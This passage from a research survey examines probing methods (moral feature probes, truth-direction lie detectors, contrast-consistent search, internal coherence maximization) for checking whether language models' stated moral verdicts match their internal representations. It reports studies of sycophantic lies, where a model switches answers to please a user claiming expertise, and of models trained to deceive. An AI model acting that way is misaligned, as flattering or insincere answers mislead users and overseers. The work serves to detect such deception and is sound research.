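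The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 feature sets tested. With "is morally" at the end, descriptive phrases like the one about the harvest activated the features 70 to 99 percent as strongly as moral phrases did. However, the feature sets captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they could have missed components that do respond to moral content.

Neuron labels can also mislead. Dasdan and colleagues used an automated tool to describe the neurons that were active while Llama 3.1-8B processed 54 moral prompts. Only about 5 percent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics, and some prominent labels reflected the setting of the prompt, such as the lever in a trolley problem. Neurons with other labels may still contribute to a moral judgment, so the low percentage does not show that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers.

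The word "morally" is mainly a problem for probes that detect whether a text is about morality. In a probe for verdicts, the wrong and the acceptable examples usually end in the same question, so "morally" cannot separate them, but words such as "stole" or "smothered" can. Pairs that share most of their words, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, reduce this risk.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) tested whether the style of a moral question can be separated from the verdict. Some questions cited a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable. Others asked the model to consider the outcomes for the people involved. Shi balanced permissive and prohibitive answers across the two styles, then trained one probe for the style and another for the dataset's labeled verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the style direction correlated at 0.90 with style and 0.03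 with the labeled verdict. Scores along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the labeled verdict and 0.02 with style. Results were similar in two other models.

A verdict probe need not be a detector of talk about rules if its "wrong" and "acceptable" training examples cite rules about equally often. If most of the "wrong" examples cited a rule and most of the "acceptable" ones did not, the probe could learn to detect the citation instead of the verdict.

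Both of Shi's probes were perfect on held-out questions built from the training templates, but new wording was much harder. The style probe got 19 of 32 newly written questions right (59 percent), a score that guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A simple keyword list got 75 percent. When Shi left the deontology part of ETHICS out of the style probe's training, the probe fell to 52 percent on that part, where both kinds of question began with the same words.

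The style direction has some influence on the model, since pushing hidden states along it moved the answers more than twice as far as pushing them along random directions. But removing both directions had almost no selective effect, so the model can evidently reach its judgments without them. A comparison of a model's words with its internal readings should therefore test the probe on phrasings that someone else wrote, and run a keyword detector on the same items. If the keyword detector does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it reads an evaluation.

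### Moral, emotional or merely unconventional?

Moral texts also tend to be emotional, and emotion is harder to control for than wording. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the six moral concerns in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Each probe separated sentences about its concern from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic.

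In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes of non-moral properties, including sentiment, grammaticality and tense. The moral probes therefore share something that the others do not, while remaining distinct from one another. However, these figures depend strongly on the choice of neutral text. When Reblitz-Richardson used one common set of neutral sentences for six non-moral probes, their average cosine rose to 0.53, about twice the moral figure.

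These probes separate moral text from neutral text, so a high score doesn't show whether the model evaluates something as right or wrong. The signal the probes share may not be specific to morality either. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the decisive control would be a matching set of probes for emotional but non-moral text, but did not run it.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison. For each of five foundations (the same list without liberty), they contrasted about 200 short scenarios with breaches of social convention written in the same format, so both groups describe someone breaking a norm. They then tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

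All five foundations separated from the conventional baseline in all seven base models (models that have only been through pre-training), but the separation was weak. The median AUROC across models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, even at the layer where the separation was greatest. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, posts about a foundation scored lower than the baseline at a third of the layers.

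Yu and colleagues also measured the sentiment of their scenarios with a tool that scores individual words. On a scale from −1 to 1, the averages ranged from −0.19 for authority to 0.21 for loyalty, with 0.01 for social conventions. So the moral scenarios did not all use more negative words than the social-convention ones, but this check cannot rule out that the model reacts to all the moral scenarios with the same general disapproval.

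Pushing hidden states along the directions did shift the models' answers to a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the push, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation. So the models encode a difference between moral and conventional matters that can influence their answers, but it is weak evidence for judging a single verdict.

### Dilemmas without a verdict

On a hard dilemma there may be no internal verdict to compare with the output. Reblitz-Richardson studied 300 scenarios in which two moral concerns conflict, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs. In one of them, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. For each pair of concerns, a new probe learned to separate the dilemmas from neutral text. Reblitz-Richardson then measured how much of the new direction came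 from the two directions for the single concerns:

*S* = ‖proj(*d*)‖²,

where *d* is the dilemma direction, scaled to length 1, and proj(*d*) is the part of it that lies in the plane of the two single-concern directions. A value of 1 would mean that the dilemma direction was made up entirely of those two. The average was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for concerns that did not occur in the dilemma and about 0.001 for random directions. Within the plane, both concerns contributed almost equally: the average balance was 0.486, where 0.5 is an even split.

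Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the two concerns, "not a pre-resolved judgment", arguing that care would dominate the direction if the model had settled such cases in favor of care. The measurement doesn't establish this, because each probe learned what distinguishes a dilemma about care and authority from neutral text. Both concerns would show up in that distinction even if the model had a firm view about the nurse elsewhere in its hidden states. About 88 percent of the dilemma direction also lies outside the plane, and some of that probably reflects the dilemmas' more narrative style. In addition, the models were base models, and nobody had asked them what the nurse should do.

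Still, if the model has formed no verdict, the probe could mislead a researcher, because it returns a number for any text. It might give the nurse's act a 70 percent chance of being "wrong" only because the description contains the word "unapproved". If the model then answered that the act was acceptable, the researcher would record a mismatch even though the model had withheld nothing. An evasive answer could also be sincere. If the model in Dasdan and colleagues' study had reached no verdict on the trolley problems it left open, a definite answer would have been more misleading than an evasive one.

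A model might also reach a verdict only while it writes its answer. Researchers can check for this by taking readings both before and during the answer. They can also ask about the same act in terms of rules and in terms of outcomes. Shi's test set includes ten scenarios in which these two framings call for opposite answers. If the reading flips with the framing, or with a rewording that keeps the meaning, the researcher has no stable internal verdict to compare with the answer and should leave the case out of the mismatch count.

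## Do lie detectors built on facts work on ethical statements?

A probe trained on true and false factual statements learns a truth direction, along which the two groups separate. Reading a model's activations along that direction could show that the model represents its own moral verdict as false, without building anyone's moral opinions into the labels. This works only if the direction carries over from factual topics like geography to ethics, and also to situations in which the model has some reason to misstate its view. There is fairly good evidence that it carries over to ethics, but poor evidence that it carries over to those situations.

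### Five kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds and trained a separate probe on each kind.

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
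| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", said of telling a jury the correct information | "This is wrong", said of the same act |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. The ethical set has 4,000 short items from the commonsense part of ETHICS.

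In Llama-3.3-70B, each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on, and the probes also "generalize effectively to one another". A probe trained on capitals and boiling points could therefore distinguish conventional moral verdicts from unconventional ones. This result slightly overstates how well the probes transfer, because the researchers chose the layer and probe type with the best average transfer among the same datasets.

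Probes trained on the five kinds of truth almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, the researchers recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then repeated the questions with a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and named an answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5 percent of the time, and the researchers counted each switch as a lie. In the honest comparison cases, the user named the model's original answer. The probes separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

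Some of these switches may have been honest. The model switched more often when it had been unsure, and deferring to a professor when unsure is not lying. But the researchers kept only cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above 50 percent, and the results were much the same when they kept only questions it had first answered correctly.

The failure matters for ethics because a user who is proud of having cheated puts similar pressure on the model. Ying and colleagues did not test moral verdicts meant to please the user, so we don't know whether a factual probe would do any better on them.

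A probe trained on all the sets, including the sycophantic lies, did well on every set. The hidden states evidently contain a direction that fits both plain facts and sycophantic lies, but training on facts alone does not find it. To train on sycophantic moral lies, a researcher would need examples already known to be lies, and the probe was meant to find such examples.

Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer by comparing their directions. The ordinary cosine predicted this poorly, because it gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions along which the hidden states barely vary. They used a weighted version instead,

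cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) · √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data, which records how much the hidden states vary in each direction. The weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary one. The definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, although the ordinary cosine between most pairs of probes was near zero. So a low ordinary cosine between a factual probe and a moral one is little evidence that they read different things.

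The researchers also erased the information that a linear probe could use for one kind of truth and retrained the probes for the others. Transfer then failed between some of the remaining kinds but still worked between others. This pattern is best explained if most of the information lies in directions that three to six of the sets share, such as one common to ethical, definitional and logical truth. They call this a spectrum, running from directions that work for every kind of truth to directions that work for only one.

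It is less clear whether the model uses the most general truth direction. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pushing the hidden states along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced it. The researchers did not try this with moral verdicts.

Training after the base-model stage seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Truth probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. The paper is inconsistent about whether the ethical examples were part of this comparison.

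### What the ethical examples test

In the ethical set, the user's message describes an act, and the probe reads a reply of "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." The set therefore tests only very short moral verdicts about particular acts. It has no general claims such as "lying to a jury is wrong", and it leaves out contested questions because the ETHICS dataset does.

The researchers supplied the replies, so none of them is a lie by the model. Good performance by the probe shows that the model's hidden states differ between the reply most people would give and the one they would reject. We can't infer from this that the probe would catch the model giving a verdict it does not hold.

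What the probe had to detect also depends on how the researchers paired acts with replies, which the paper does not specify. If every act came with the same reply, the probe could succeed by detecting only whether the act was bad. That would not work if each act came with both replies, because "This is wrong" is true of a bad act and false of a good one. The probe would then have to detect whether the reply fits the act.

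Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a more general version of the keyword check. The floor is the score that simple features of the input, such as its wording, can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The informative number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg re-examined four influential probing results, including one on truth, and found that some held up while others were largely explained by the text itself. For the ethical set, the baseline should be what can be predicted from the words describing the act and the words of the reply together.

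AUROC also doesn't show where to put the cutoff between true and false, because it only measures ranking. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports that probes trained on short moral statements still ranked longer dilemmas above neutral text in more than 90 percent of pairs, but their cutoffs no longer fit. Sturgeon and colleagues saw a similar shift when they moved a truth probe from plain text to a chat format. A researcher needs a cutoff to call a single verdict a mismatch, and setting one for moral statements probably requires labeled moral examples, which would reintroduce the opinions the method was supposed to avoid.

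### Truth, approval or the expected answer?

Even a probe that detects whether a reply fits the act may be detecting something other than truth. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose each of 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The hidden states' position along their direction of greatest variation predicted the model's choice well (a correlation of 0.89).

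The researchers then derived a second direction from true and false statements about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'". The statements' positions along the two directions correlated at 0.995, and the researchers concluded that a single axis represents both "what is good" and "what is true". If so, a factual probe might work on ethical statements because it detects general approval.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because when true and false statements form two well-separated groups, any two directions that separate them will give strongly correlated positions, even if the directions differ in other respects. The steering experiments are more convincing, because pushing the hidden states along the direction found with value statements changed the model's answers to factual questions and its reasoning. For example, when asked about toads and frogs, the model stressed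 their differences when pushed toward "no" and their shared classification when pushed toward "yes".

Another possibility is that the directions found for factual and ethical answers track "what behavior the model thinks is correct", as Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. Using yes-or-no questions, they found one direction for factual answers and another for ethical answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. After that, false answers scored as factual and unethical ones as ethical.

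If developers have trained a model to condemn cheating, then condemning cheating is the correct answer for it to give, so the verdict would score as true whether or not the model held that view. This would be the worst case for detecting insincerity. The researchers made their factual direction more robust by adding opposite-day examples to its training set, but they did not do the same for their ethical direction.

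Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of their truth probe. This suggests that endorsement and truth are distinct inside the model, although a low cosine does not prove this, for the reason given above. They also warn that their truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

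Researchers could test whether a factual probe responds to general approval by varying the truth and pleasantness of statements independently. "The plague killed millions of people" is true and unpleasant, while "Nobody ever died of the plague" is false and pleasant. If the probe gives the second sentence a higher score, it may give "copying in an exam is wrong" a low score just because that sentence is about something bad.

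### The trouble with "not"

Moral verdicts often contain "not", which early truth probes handled badly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a model now long out of date, using affirmative statements about several subjects, and tested them on a subject left out of training. Accuracy on scientific facts was 81 to 83 percent, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41 percent, below the 50 percent or so expected from guessing.

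When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes' accuracy on the negated facts rose only slightly, to between 53 and 60 percent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training sets, rather than truth itself.

A score below chance means that the probe is systematically reversed. Bürger and colleagues later explained this with two directions, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked both through the layers of a model. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *q* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

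*h* = μ + *t* · *g* + *t* · *q* · *s*,

where μ is the average hidden state for statements of that form, *g* is a general truth direction and *s* is a direction whose meaning flips when the sentence contains "not". Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ along *g* + *s*, so a difference-of-means probe learns that direction. Among negated statements they differ along *g* − *s*. How well the probe separates the negated statements therefore depends on

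(*g* + *s*) · (*g* − *s*) = ‖*g*‖² − ‖*s*‖².

If *s* is the longer of the two, this number is negative and the probe gets negated statements backward.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between *s* and *g* changes with depth. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on their negated versions. At layer 7, *s* accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and *g* for about 10 percent. The two were about equal at layer 12. In the middle layers, *g* accounted for more than *s*, and the probe classified negated statements well.

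How well a probe generalizes also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5. They probed Llama-3.1-8B near the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures they attribute to the model.

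Training on both affirmative and negated statements largely fixes this. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction fitted this way separated true from false perfectly within each form in Qwen3-32B. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the related point that a badly fitted probe can score below chance on a model trained to deceive, even though the model's hidden states still encode which statements are true.

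The same equation suggests a check for ethics. Approving and condemning verdicts could differ the way affirmative and negated statements do, with a direction that means "true" for one and "false" for the other. A single AUROC for all verdicts could hide this, so researchers should also compute one for each kind. This is particularly important for Ying and colleagues' probes because many of the false statements in their factual sets came from adding "not" to a true one. A probe could partly learn that "not" goes with falsehood, which would lower its score for "This is not wrong".

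### Moral claims have no answer key

A lie detector needs labels for what the model believes. For simple facts, such as facts about Paris, researchers assume that a capable model believes what is well known, so they use the truth as the label. The corresponding assumption for ethics is that the model holds the moral views most people hold. But that is what researchers are trying to find out by comparing what the model says with what can be read inside it.

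*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that a probe may pick up what people commonly believe instead of what is true. With facts, researchers can check for this using popular misconceptions, where the two differ. They can't do the same with the ETHICS labels, which rest on agreement and so can't separate a true moral claim from a popular one. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), which tests models under social pressure, uses a set of common misconceptions for part of its factual half. Its moral half uses ETHICS, whose labels it treats as a working reference, "not objective moral truth".

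Some philosophers hold that moral sentences are neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on factual material with a third class for statements that are neither. One probe based on the difference of means wrongly sorted these statements into true or false, even with an added procedure for handling uncertain cases. So when a probe labels a moral claim "true", that is no evidence that the model treats the claim as one that can be true. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a probe's boundary moves when researchers change the definition of truth. Applied to moral statements, the same measurement would show how much the probe's labels depend on a choice that philosophers have not settled.

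The lack of labels matters most for contested questions. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on uncontroversial acts, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes correctly classified about 99 percent of new uncontroversial acts. The researchers then instructed the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied the probes to 300 acts on 30 disputed topics, including abortion and gun ownership.

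For acts that conservatives would be expected to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 percent with the liberal instruction and between 67 and 97 percent with the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. The partisan labels were another model's guesses about who would endorse each act, so they can't be used to determine which reading is correct. These probes learned from moral labels, but a probe trained on facts would have the same problem. Even if it were accurate on capital cities and clear-cut acts, a researcher couldn't use that accuracy to decide which of two opposite readings about abortion to believe.

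## Can a model's moral stance be found without human labels?

Moral labels reflect the opinions of the people who supplied them, so some researchers have tried to work without labels by looking for scores or answers that are logically consistent with each other.

### Training a probe on consistency alone

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS was designed for factual questions and relies on the logical rule that the true answer to a clear-cut question can be yes or no, but not both.

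To apply it to ethics, a researcher could take the question "Is it wrong to copy in an exam?" and complete it once with "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions, and the researcher records the hidden state at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" version and the average "No" hidden state from every "No" version. A linear probe then gives each version a score between 0 and 1. Training makes the following loss, averaged over all questions, as small as possible:

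loss = [ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + min( p(yes), p(no) )²

The first term rewards consistency, because it is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because it is small only when at least one score is near 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01. Without the confidence term, the probe could get zero loss by scoring everything 0.5, and without the consistency term it could do so by scoring everything 0.

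Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so the loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues tried both interpretations on their test questions and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also suggest using conjunctions to choose between the interpretations, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71 percent accuracy across five models, all now very old. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one answer, averaged 67 percent, and a probe trained with labels averaged 84 percent. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of each new one. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80 to 71 percent, while CCS stayed above 80. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the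 drop, and the result may not show that CCS can find the correct answer inside a model when its output is wrong. The researchers did not test CCS on models that lie.

The confidence term is also a poor fit for moral dilemmas. It penalizes a score of 0.5 even when the model has reached no verdict, so training pushes the probe toward a definite answer.

### Harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) adapts CCS to socially harmful claims. It uses pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". One dataset of 622 pairs mixes rewordings like this with negations, and another of 625 pairs is meant to contain only negations. Each statement has a "Yes" and a "No" version, so the probe produces four scores per pair: *S*₊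 and *S*₋ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and *H*₊ and *H*₋ for the harmful one.

The researchers call their method Polarity-Aware CCS, and it summarizes the four scores in two metrics. Polar Consistency checks whether accepting the safe statement gets about the same score as rejecting the harmful one, and vice versa:

PC = ½ [ (*S*₊ − *H*₋)² + (*S*₋ − *H*₊)² ] · sign(*S*₊ − *H*₊) · sign(*H*₋ − *S*₋)

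A small positive value is good. The value is negative if the probe favors one statement when the answer is "Yes" and the other when it is "No". The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = *S*₊ · *H*₊ + *S*₋ · *H*₋

The paper illustrates the metrics with four simulated cases:

| Simulated case | *S*₊ | *S*₋ | *H*₊ | *H*₋ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
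| Favors the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favors the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In the first case, PC is ½[(0.92 − 0.89)² + (0.08 − 0.11)²] = 0.0009, and both signs are positive. CI is 0.92 · 0.11 + 0.08 · 0.89 = 0.17. In the second case, PC is ½[(0.14 − 0.09)² + (0.86 − 0.91)²] = 0.0025. Both signs are negative, so their product is positive again, and CI is 0.20.

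A model that accepts the stereotype and one that rejects it therefore get almost the same result. The small difference comes only from the numbers chosen for the example. Swapping the safe and harmful scores in either formula doesn't change the value, so the metrics measure how coherent the scores are but not whether the model accepts the stereotype.

The extended version of *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) warns that relying on a single metric can lead to wrong conclusions. The case with no clear preference has the lowest Contradiction Index in the table, and a probe that scored everything 0.5 would have a perfect Polar Consistency of 0.

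The third measure, separation accuracy, is the share of statements that the probe sorts correctly into harmful and safe. Calculating it requires labels, and the researchers had already made the moral judgments when they wrote the pairs. The method is label-free only in that the probe is trained without these judgments.

Separation accuracy may not reveal which side a model favors either. The paper describes the first two simulated cases as both having high accuracy, which suggests that separation in either direction counts. In a talk titled *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in LMs*, Agarwal (2025) said that the layers with high accuracy give high scores to safe statements and low scores to harmful ones. This may be right, but it depends on which end of the probe's scale means "true", and the loss does not determine that. The paper does not explain how the researchers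 decided. They could have used plain facts to decide, if the same direction works for facts and for moral claims.

### What the 16 models showed

The researchers trained a probe on each layer of 16 models, from early ones like GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with up to 9 billion parameters. Guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy. In the models with at least 2 billion parameters, accuracy was above 62.5 percent in about half of the layers (52.4 percent) and at least 75 percent in 28 percent of them. In the smaller models, those shares were only 19 percent and 1.6 percent.

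Even the better layers were far from the ideal case. Among layers with at least 75 percent accuracy in the larger models, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41. A probe that scored everything 0.5 would get 0.50. A symmetrical probe would get 0.41 by scoring the favored statement about 0.71 and the other 0.29, a fairly weak preference.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles". In the larger models, this shifted Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322, while the two main datasets differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 on these measures. The word "not" was about equally common in harmful and safe statements, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting it.

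The control makes it unlikely that the probe responds only to the topic of a statement. But removing "not" also changes what the sentence means, which would affect any probe that responds to meaning, including one for hostility or unpleasantness. Many of the negation pairs also differ by more than "not". For example, the safe partner of "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is "Women excel in leadership roles". In one smaller model, a version of DeBERTa trained on hate speech, the pattern of separation looked much the same with "ttt" as with "not".

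Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with higher accuracy, lower values on both metrics and less variation between layers. The paper reports the direction of these changes but not their average size. The tuned models could have adopted better values, or they could have learned which statements people disapprove of. Some had been trained specifically to detect harmful content, so we would expect them to distinguish it better from harmless content regardless of what they "believed".

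The study did not ask the models whether they agreed with the statements, so it could not compare the internal readings with the models' own answers. The paper says that its method finds signals not apparent in the models' output, but it examines only the internal readings and contains no evidence that any model concealed a harmful view. A follow-up could ask each model the same yes-or-no questions and compare its answer probabilities with the probe's scores.

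### The probe may find whatever stands out most

CCS scores may also fail to track truth even if they are perfectly coherent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth can satisfy the CCS loss. If *h* is 1 when a question has a given property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe with p(yes) = *h* and p(no) = 1 − *h* is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. This holds for any property that a question either has or lacks, such as "most people would disapprove of this act", "a conservative would disapprove" or "the question mentions a child".

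The proof does not establish that training will find such a probe, or that the probe can be linear. The researchers tested this by giving Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed", often perfectly.

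In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the movie review's sentiment. In another version, Alice disliked capitalism and always misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her errors on new texts about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the movie-review test may have responded only to whether Alice's word matched the answer, not to her beliefs.

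They also found that CCS agreed closely with principal component analysis, the technique behind BERT's "moral direction". That technique ignores consistency, so CCS's logical consistency requirement apparently had little effect on its results.

Better consistency requirements might not help. A model trained on human writing can predict it better by tracking what different political groups and cultures believe, and each set of beliefs may be about as coherent as the model's own. Collin Burns has replied that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many such features. Burns's reply is weak in ethics even if the list is short, because two political groups' moral views may differ only on contested questions, where there are no agreed answers to check against.

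Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on more natural material and found none that worked reliably. One dataset contained political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With Llama 3.1 8B, almost every method sorted these statements mainly by political leaning, even when the prompt was about correctness. In a dataset of online comments, most methods followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about explicitness.

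The toxicity result is a problem for Polarity-Aware CCS because many of the paper's harmful statements are crude insults to a group, so a probe could separate them from the safe ones by detecting abusive language. Researchers could check this by adding statements that are harsh but defensible ("Slave traders were monsters") and others that are polite but harmful ("Some peoples are happier when others govern them").

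Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to math problems with political value claims. They wanted extreme scores for the math, which has right answers, and middling ones for the value claims. But the methods were about as confident on the value claims as on the math. A confident score on a moral question is therefore weak evidence that the model has a settled view. The researchers say the mixture was artificial, and the difference between the two sources may have affected some methods' scores.

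*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an attempt to repair CCS by grouping similar hidden states and normalizing each group separately, which is meant to remove prominent features unrelated to truth. Canavan and colleagues tried this method on some of their material, and their conclusions did not change. They also warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because people use label-free methods where they have no labels to expose a mistake.

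### Moral labels from a model's own predictions

Another approach leaves hidden states aside and looks for coherence in a model's outputs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their algorithm internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels with a high value of

*U* = α · Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all other labeled examples) − *I*,

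where *yᵢ* is the label for statement *xᵢ*, *I* counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from all the others.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step, the algorithm picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers *U*, though less often as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck with a bad early set of labels.

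One of the paper's examples has two pairs of opposite claims. The first pair is "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse, and the second makes the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires only that one claim in each pair be true, but the model's predictions favor the labels that make honesty and correct code more harmless. ICM has an advantage over CCS here because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose ordinary meanings help determine which claims get which label.

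ICM still depends on which concepts stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to ethics. They used the base versions of four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and followed each claim with "I think this Claim is", for the model to complete with "True" or "False". The claims came from the ETHICS dataset and from a sample of 2,024 judgments in Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments.

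On Norm Bank, the ICM labels matched human labels at least 81 percent of the time in every model, more often than the direct answers of either the base or the chat versions did. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, Llama 3.1 8B went from 65 percent agreement with the base model's direct answers to 86 percent with ICM, and Mistral 7B went from 67 to 96 percent. Agreement improved least on the utilitarian part, for example from 52 to 60 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model (a model that scores answers during training) built from ICM labels reached 71 to 75 percent on Norm Bank, close to the result for one built from human labels.

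The researchers also tested 8,094 statements that combine human rights with social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The base models failed to affirm the right in 12 percent of cases and the chat models in 10 percent, compared with 4 percent for the ICM labels. The researchers treat these failures as social bias, but some may be accurate descriptions of the world. For example, rejecting "people from North Korea have the right to leave their country" may reflect how that country treats its citizens. All the models made far fewer errors when the statements said "should have" instead of "have".

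### What a gap between elicited and ordinary answers means

Base models may show these gaps because they have not been trained to answer questions, which is a simpler explanation than moral views hidden by their ordinary answers. They continue text, and a single claim gives them little information about the task. ICM supplies many labeled claims as context, which can also correct a constant preference for "True" or "False". Correcting such a preference alone raised one small model's accuracy on logic problems from 50 to 81 percent.

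The gap between ICM labels and a chat model's answers is harder to interpret because the labels come from the base model and the answers come from a version with further training. That training may have changed how the model judges acts, what it will output, or only how it responds to the question format.

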